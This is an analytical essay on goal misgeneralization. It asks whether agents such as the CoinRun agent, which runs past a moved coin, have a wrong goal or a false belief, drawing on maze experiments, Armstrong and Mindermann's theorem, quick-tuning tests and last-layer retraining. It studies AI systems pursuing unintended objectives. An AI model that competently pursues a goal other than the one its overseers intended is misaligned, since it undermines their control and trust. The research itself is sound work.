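Retraining an agent that already has the wrong objective may not remove that objective. Brown and Young studied this by training agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then, in most cases, a second one. Each stage lasted 3 million time steps. Their main analysis covers 108 such sequences, and they trained 190 more agents on sequences that included distractors, which were objects that earned no reward. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to reach.

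They then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. It gives an object with features φ the value φ · *Sw*. The vector *w* changes during training, and the matrix *S*, which is the same for all agents, describes how readily they learn about each feature and how much they confuse one with another. Training on a goal raises its value until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. If training runs to completion without distractors, the result is approximately

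*w*(new) = *w* + [(1/τ − φ · *Sw*) / ‖*S*ᵀφ‖²] *S*ᵀφ.

A simple example shows what this implies. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, the agent confuses none of them, their values start at 0, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 2:

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

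In the last row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only one more unit of value, and red and cross share that unit. This broadly matches what Brown and Young observed in their real agents.

The method used 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents, and predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases with a clear preference. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered this to 79.03%. Brown and Young also fitted the method only to agents with one training goal, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two. Its average error (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect prediction) was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that considered only the last goal and 0.378 for assuming that all outcomes were equally likely. The order of the stages mattered less. On the full set of agents, a version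 that ignored order had an error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the complete method.

If CoinRun agents learn in a similar way, an agent retrained on moved coins might keep its tendency to go right, which might slow its learning about coins. Slow progress in a quick-tuning test would then not show that the agent had been unable to detect coins before retraining. This is another reason to compare it with an agent trained on invisible coins, because that agent should have much the same tendency.

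The method does not separate detecting a feature from valuing it. For example, black may have had little influence because the agents had trouble picking out black objects against the black walls, or because they saw them well enough but learned to rely on shape. Either would appear as a low value for black in the fitted model.

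## Whether retained capabilities settle the classification

Two hypothetical agents have learned to complete CoinRun levels. One pursues the right-hand end of the level. The other pursues the coin, but its network represents the coin as being at the right-hand end whatever the image shows. When researchers move the coin, both agents dodge the enemies, clear the obstacles, run past the coin and reach the wall. They take the same path even though the first has the wrong goal and the second has a false belief about where the coin is.

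Any test that uses only paths will therefore give both agents the same score. The probability of a path τ is

*p*(τ) = *p*(*s*₀) × Π π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), multiplied over all time steps *t*.

Here π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) is the agent's probability of choosing action *a*ₜ when it receives image *o*ₜ, and *P* describes how the game responds. If two agents have the same π for every image in the test, each path has the same probability for both, and anything calculated from the paths has the same average. That includes the number of coins collected, the return, the score on a proxy, and the comparison between the agent mixture and the device mixture. Both agents would also meet a simpler definition that some researchers have proposed, on which a system misgeneralizes its goal if it was trained for one goal and does better at another in new conditions.

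The argument applies only if the two policies agree on all the test images. Someone who doesn't find their glasses in the usual place will look elsewhere, and we can infer from the search that they wanted the glasses. The CoinRun agent never makes such a correction. One could reasonably object to saying that the agent has a fixed belief about the coin, because a "belief" that no evidence can change is only another description of where the agent goes. But the original network has no memory, and its training never rewarded searching, so we shouldn't expect a correction on either reading. The objection also doesn't apply to an agent whose coin detector works only beside the end wall, since that agent responds to some evidence and can still take the same path through the test levels.

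### Fitting the goal to the behaviour

A second problem arises when researchers measure capability against the agent's own behavioural objective, as Hubinger's definition of capability robustness requires. The observer infers that objective from the agent's behaviour, and would reject any objective the agent achieved badly because it would explain the behaviour poorly. Any agent that fails coherently will therefore appear to have kept its capabilities, whatever caused the failure. The procedure can still identify an agent that wanders at random, but not a missing ability that leaves the agent's behaviour orderly.

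Treating retained capabilities as decisive could even reclassify a standard example of capability failure as goal misgeneralization. When Shah and colleagues flipped their agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. "Stay near the top of the map" describes this behaviour very well, and the agent is good at it. Shah and colleagues can avoid this conclusion because they look for a non-trivial task on which the model scores near the optimum. That seems sensible, but it requires judging which tasks are trivial. "Move right" is about as simple a goal as "stay near the top", and the CoinRun agent looks capable mainly because it jumps and dodges on the way.

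Researchers can reduce the circularity by choosing the proxy in advance, so that an observer can't invent a goal to suit whatever the agent does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in Keys and Chests, where they needed the proxy to sort the training levels. But the two agents at the start of this section would still get equal scores on a proxy chosen in advance.

In a comment on *2-D Robustness*, the user William_S proposed a way to measure capability separately from alignment. Researchers would first use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the agent's behaviour in new conditions. They would then train a new system until it did as well on that reward as the original agent, and count the training steps it needed. A higher count would indicate that the original agent was more capable.

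For the CoinRun agent, the inferred reward would probably be for reaching the right-hand end. A new system would need a lot of training to get there as reliably, so the original agent would count as highly capable. Its ability to detect coins would not affect the result, because the inferred reward does not involve coins. The measure may be useful for comparing two systems, and William_S hoped that it would depend less on human judgement. But using it means choosing the objective to fit the behaviour. William_S also considered training the new system to copy the original's behaviour instead, but noted that it would then be harder to tell when the copy had become as competent as the original.

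### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty is general. They asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. Because people make systematic mistakes, the machine would have to infer both a person's reward function *R* and their planner *p*. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and limits of reasoning. The machine observes only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

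Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = π. The proof takes one line because *p* can be the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. More observation would not help, since they already assume that the observer knows the complete policy and how the environment works.

At least three pairs of planner and reward produce the CoinRun agent's policy:

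| Planner | Reward | Description of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses good actions and has the coin's true position | Reaching the right-hand end | Wrong goal, no false belief |
| Chooses good actions but always places the coin at the right-hand end | Reaching the coin | Right goal, false belief |
| Runs right, jumps and dodges, whatever the reward is | None | No goal, only a set of habits |

The last pair is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a degenerate pair, which one can construct for any policy. Another degenerate pair combines a planner that always chooses the lowest-scoring action with a reward function that gives the agent's actual choices the lowest scores. On that description, the CoinRun agent runs right because doing so scores lowest. This is implausible, but the agent's behaviour doesn't rule it out.

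Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural response, preferring the simplest pair, does not solve the problem. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so a pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the sensible one. These results are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours any pair.

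Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair for a human is more complex than the degenerate ones. That may not hold for CoinRun, where the agent is much simpler than a person. "Reach the right-hand end" might be a simpler explanation of the agent's behaviour than "reach the coin", which also requires a false belief. But the shortest description of a policy need not match how the network computes it.

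The same analysis explains why the definition from Langosco and colleagues favours the goal reading. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy given a reward as

*P*(π | *R*) = Σ *P*(π | *R*, *p*) *P*(*p*), summed over planners *p*,

and point out that it has no value until someone supplies *P*(*p*), the prior probability of each planner. The agent mixture needs a similar quantity, the probability of a path given a reward. One popular choice that Langosco and colleagues mention makes this probability proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), so that paths with more reward are more likely. This in effect assumes a planner that makes random errors but has no systematic false beliefs. If an agent consistently goes to the wrong place, the formula can explain this only by a different reward.

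*World Models in Pieces* (2026) contains a similar theorem about beliefs. It concerns an agent that does badly at every goal in some set, meaning that its chance of success is less than 1 − γ times the best possible chance. For any δ smaller than γ, there is a false model of the environment in which the same policy has at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance at every goal. An observer can then describe the failing agent as a competent one with false beliefs.

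The theorem also gives a minimum size for the error. At least one transition probability in the false model must differ from the true one by more than

(γ − δ) *P*max / ((2 − δ)*n*),

where *P*max is the best possible chance of success in the real environment and *n* is the maximum depth of the goals, roughly the number of stages they involve. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1, *P*max = 1 and *n* = 4, the minimum is about 0.105. So a model that is wrong by little more than ten percentage points about one transition might be enough, though the theorem does not guarantee that so small an error will do. It also doesn't show that the agent contains any such model.

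Together, the two results allow an observer to put the same failure down entirely to the agent's reward or entirely to its beliefs.

### Evidence from outside the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't separate capabilities from objectives without further assumptions. Some researchers reply that this result is less damaging than it looks because we often have other information. People can frequently tell whether someone failed through incompetence or had different aims, and researchers can often make a good guess about an AI system by fine-tuning it or changing its prompt. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that people judge each other's irrationality and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply.

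In some robots, a missing capability is fairly easy to distinguish from a wrong goal. Engineers write down a reward, and the robot searches for a sequence of movements that scores well on it. In an unfamiliar setting, the search may settle on a poor sequence because finding a good one is too hard. An observer who assumed the search was perfect would infer the wrong reward, but the engineers can check the program and see that the search failed. The CoinRun agent has no written reward to check, because the game's reward only shaped its weights during training.

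Fine-tuning can provide information that the policy alone does not. Two networks may give the same action probabilities for every image but have different internal features, so the same extra training could change one much faster than the other. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of evidence, since it applies to an observer who has only the policy. Retraining an agent with a different reward also gives some evidence about its planner, because a planner specifies what the agent would do for other rewards. This evidence is indirect, since training may change the planner too.

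### What counts as quick tuning

Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test relies on evidence of this kind. In principle, it can distinguish an agent that detects a moved coin but is indifferent to it from an agent that can't detect it, because the second agent would first have to learn to detect moved coins.

The main difficulty is that the definition sets no threshold for "quick". Suppose an agent trained with invisible coins needs 20 million steps to learn to collect moved coins. Most people would call the original agent capable if it needed 1 million steps and not if it needed 18 million, but the definition doesn't settle the case of 8 million.

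As Shah and colleagues define the terms, the difference between a wrong goal and a missing capability is also one of degree, with no definite boundary. They note that the goals consistent with a model's behaviour are exactly the capabilities it exhibits without tuning. An agent that needs no tuning to collect moved coins has the right goal. If it needs a little tuning, it has the wrong goal, and if it needs a lot, it lacks the capability.

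Tree Gridworld, one of Shah and colleagues' own examples, falls in the uncertain range. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it chops so poorly that getting better always increases its reward. Eventually it becomes good enough to destroy nearly all the trees in most copies of the environment. It then earns almost nothing for a long period before it learns to chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralization, in which the wrong goal is to chop as fast as possible.

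It is unclear whether the agent could have chopped sustainably when it destroyed the trees. The long recovery suggests that it could not. But with hardly any trees left, the agent had little to learn from, so the delay may be due more to the environment than to the agent. Shah and colleagues list its capability as chopping trees "at a given speed". The agent was capable all along under that broad description, although it might have been unable to judge when to slow down.

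The test works better when the necessary change is obviously small. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each example, the model had to ask for the unknown values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and after receiving the answer it correctly gave 8. Few people would say that the model lacked the capability, since it could evidently do the arithmetic, and adding an example without unknowns to the prompt would presumably have stopped the unnecessary question.

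Even with a threshold, the test would measure what an agent could soon learn, which may differ from what it could do when it failed. The CoinRun network already has features for buzzsaws and enemies, and might need little training to develop one for moved coins. An agent that had no way of finding the coin during the original test could then count as capable. An agent that could find the coin might also count as incapable, if a habit of running right slows its learning.

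### Detecting and aiming in image classifiers

It can be hard to tell which part of an image classifier detects features and which part pursues a goal. A classifier that identifies wolves by the snow behind them only outputs a label, so an observer can't point to a separate skill, as they could with an agent that still jumps over obstacles. Researchers have also disagreed about a classifier that mislabels a picture of a panda. One called this a failure of capability, and another asked why it was not a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

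Many classifiers have a final layer that combines features into a score. Write φ₁ for a feature that equals +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky, and φ₂ for one that equals +1 for snow and −1 for grass. The score is

*w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂,

and the classifier answers "wolf" if it is positive. Suppose the training pictures mostly show wolves on snow and huskies on grass, and training produces the weights *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 1.5. A wolf on grass then scores 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the classifier calls it a husky. If researchers retrain only the final layer, on a small set where both animals appear equally often on both backgrounds, the weights might become 2 and 0. The same wolf now scores 2, and the classifier gets it right.

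Last-layer retraining works only if the network already computes φ₁. If the network had learned only the snow feature, no choice of final weights would beat guessing on the balanced set. Retraining can therefore reveal a feature that the classifier had but gave too little weight.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that retraining only a classifier's last layer was enough to make it robust to misleading features. The argument for the method is that ordinary training teaches a network the relevant features well enough, even if the classifier then relies on others. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it could improve accuracy for the groups on which a classifier did worst, but that the retrained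 classifier remained susceptible to misleading features.

These results make the goal reading of CoinRun more plausible by analogy, because a network can learn a feature and then neglect it. But the analogy is limited. Le and colleagues describe the misleading features as strongly correlated with the labels, which can leave some counterexamples in the training data. CoinRun training had none because the coin was always at the end of the level, so the network had less reason to learn a separate feature for the coin.

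Researchers could retrain only the last layer of the CoinRun actor. If the actor then collected coins that had been moved, that would be strong evidence that the network already had a usable coin feature. A failure would be harder to interpret, because earlier layers may detect the coin even if the features near the output don't represent it. Trinh and colleagues found no sign of the coin in those later features.

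Even successful retraining might not settle what to call the original fault. The final weights determine which pictures the classifier labels "wolf", so one person could say that the old weights made it aim at snow, and another that they made it unable to recognize a wolf on grass. The distinction is a little clearer in CoinRun, because detecting a coin is different from moving towards it.

### Recent work on both sides of the line

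Researchers have continued to draw the line between goals and capabilities in different places. Friedl and colleagues come closest to requiring that a misgeneralizing agent have a correct model of the world. Their definition mentions only optimal behaviour, but they cite a theorem showing that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that behaves nearly optimally under every change of conditions must have a nearly correct model of the environment. Their proof that training can lead to goal misgeneralization also uses an agent that has a correct model of the world and only its objective wrong, unlike a CoinRun agent that is mistaken about where the coin is.

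The theorem still doesn't rule out such an agent. It covers decisions that affect only the agent's utility, whereas each move in CoinRun also changes the agent's situation (Friedl and colleagues mention a partial extension to such cases). It also requires that the utility depend suitably on the world. The coin's position doesn't affect whether an agent reaches the right-hand end, so even optimal success at getting there doesn't show that the agent knows where the coin is. The agent with the false belief would therefore meet the definition itself. Read literally, the definition would also exclude every agent in these experiments, because none of them plays perfectly. To apply it to real agents, researchers would have to allow some error.

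Other researchers think that a wrong goal can result from a false belief. They trace goal misgeneralization to causal confusion, in which a system mistakenly believes that something accompanying the reward causes it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* takes a related view of agents that plan by generating their own targets, describing goal misgeneralization as "a form of delusional planning behaviors".

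In one of its test games, an agent needs both a sword and a shield to defeat a monster, and cannot drop either item after picking it up. About 3% of the targets that the agent's model generated were situations that could never occur in the game. Another 5% or so could occur but were no longer reachable, such as being without the sword after picking it up. An agent that mistakes such a target for a reachable one may plan around it. To address this, the paper proposes an evaluator that estimates how many steps away each target is, so that the agent can reject impossible ones.

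According to the thesis, correcting these beliefs reduces both kinds of failure. For these agents, a single false belief can therefore count as both a missing capability and the cause of a wrong goal.

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, applies the label "goal misgeneralization" to an agent trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. Its policy was a decision tree, a readable sequence of yes-or-no questions about nearby squares. Marton saw from the tree that the agent had learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava, but had not learned to go around the lava.

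By the standard Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun, getting stuck is a capability failure. They also hold that goal misgeneralization requires a training environment diverse enough to teach robust skills, and this agent had trained on a single layout. Saying that its goal was to follow the wall, and that it did this capably until something got in the way, would again be choosing the goal to fit the behaviour.

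Marton then retrained the agent with the goal and the lava in random places. The new tree could identify the goal, and the agent solved the randomized levels. A decision tree has no hidden layers that could detect the goal without affecting the agent's actions. If no node in the tree tests for the goal, the agent neither detects nor pursues it, and even knowing the whole policy gives us no basis for choosing between the two readings. The choice makes more sense for a neural network like the CoinRun agent's, because it may compute a feature that its actor doesn't use.

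### A category that leaves the cause open

A defender of the usual classification can accept all of this and say that goal misgeneralization was not meant to identify an internal fault. Shah and colleagues' definition, for example, does not require the model to represent a goal. It covers systems that act competently toward the wrong outcome, whatever the cause, because these can do more harm than systems that break down.

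The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similarly broad definition, in which a model may draw "incorrect general lessons from its training data". Those lessons could be about what to pursue or about where things are. The report also says that the agent went to the coin's "original location", which would fit an agent that was mistaken about where the coin was.

Brown and Young provide perhaps the best evidence that a behavioural category can be useful. They found a maze agent's preferences largely consistent and could predict many of them from its training, without asking whether the agent could detect both objects. More varied training can also prevent some of these failures, even if nobody knows their cause.

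The category is less helpful for choosing a remedy or for predicting how larger systems will fail. Some researchers expect capability failures to become rarer and goal failures to become worse as systems grow. If they use CoinRun as evidence that goal failures will become worse, they need to know which kind of failure it is, and competent behaviour in the wrong direction is not enough to show that.

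The verdict on each experiment also depends on the definition used. The three verdict columns below apply, in order, the definitions of Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Friedl and colleagues. The third definition allows some error and also requires that the agent do very badly on the intended objective. "Undecided" marks cases where a quick-tuning test could help but nobody appears to have published one.

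| Experiment | Low reward, goal-directed path | Capable of the intended goal | Near-optimal for another objective | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Goal misgeneralization | Undecided | Goal misgeneralization | Whether the network has a usable signal for moved coins |
| Cheese always in the corner | Goal misgeneralization | Undecided | Goal misgeneralization | Whether this network detects cheese elsewhere |
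| Cheese in a 5 by 5 region | Only in mazes where the mouse misses the cheese | Probably capable, but its other goal is unclear | Doubtful, since no simple objective fits | Whether the mouse can find a route to distant cheese |
| Line against gem | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer | Which object the designer wanted |
| Keys and Chests | Only if the agent leaves chests unopened | Undecided | Only if the agent leaves many chests unopened | How many chests it leaves, and whether it can tell when it has enough keys |
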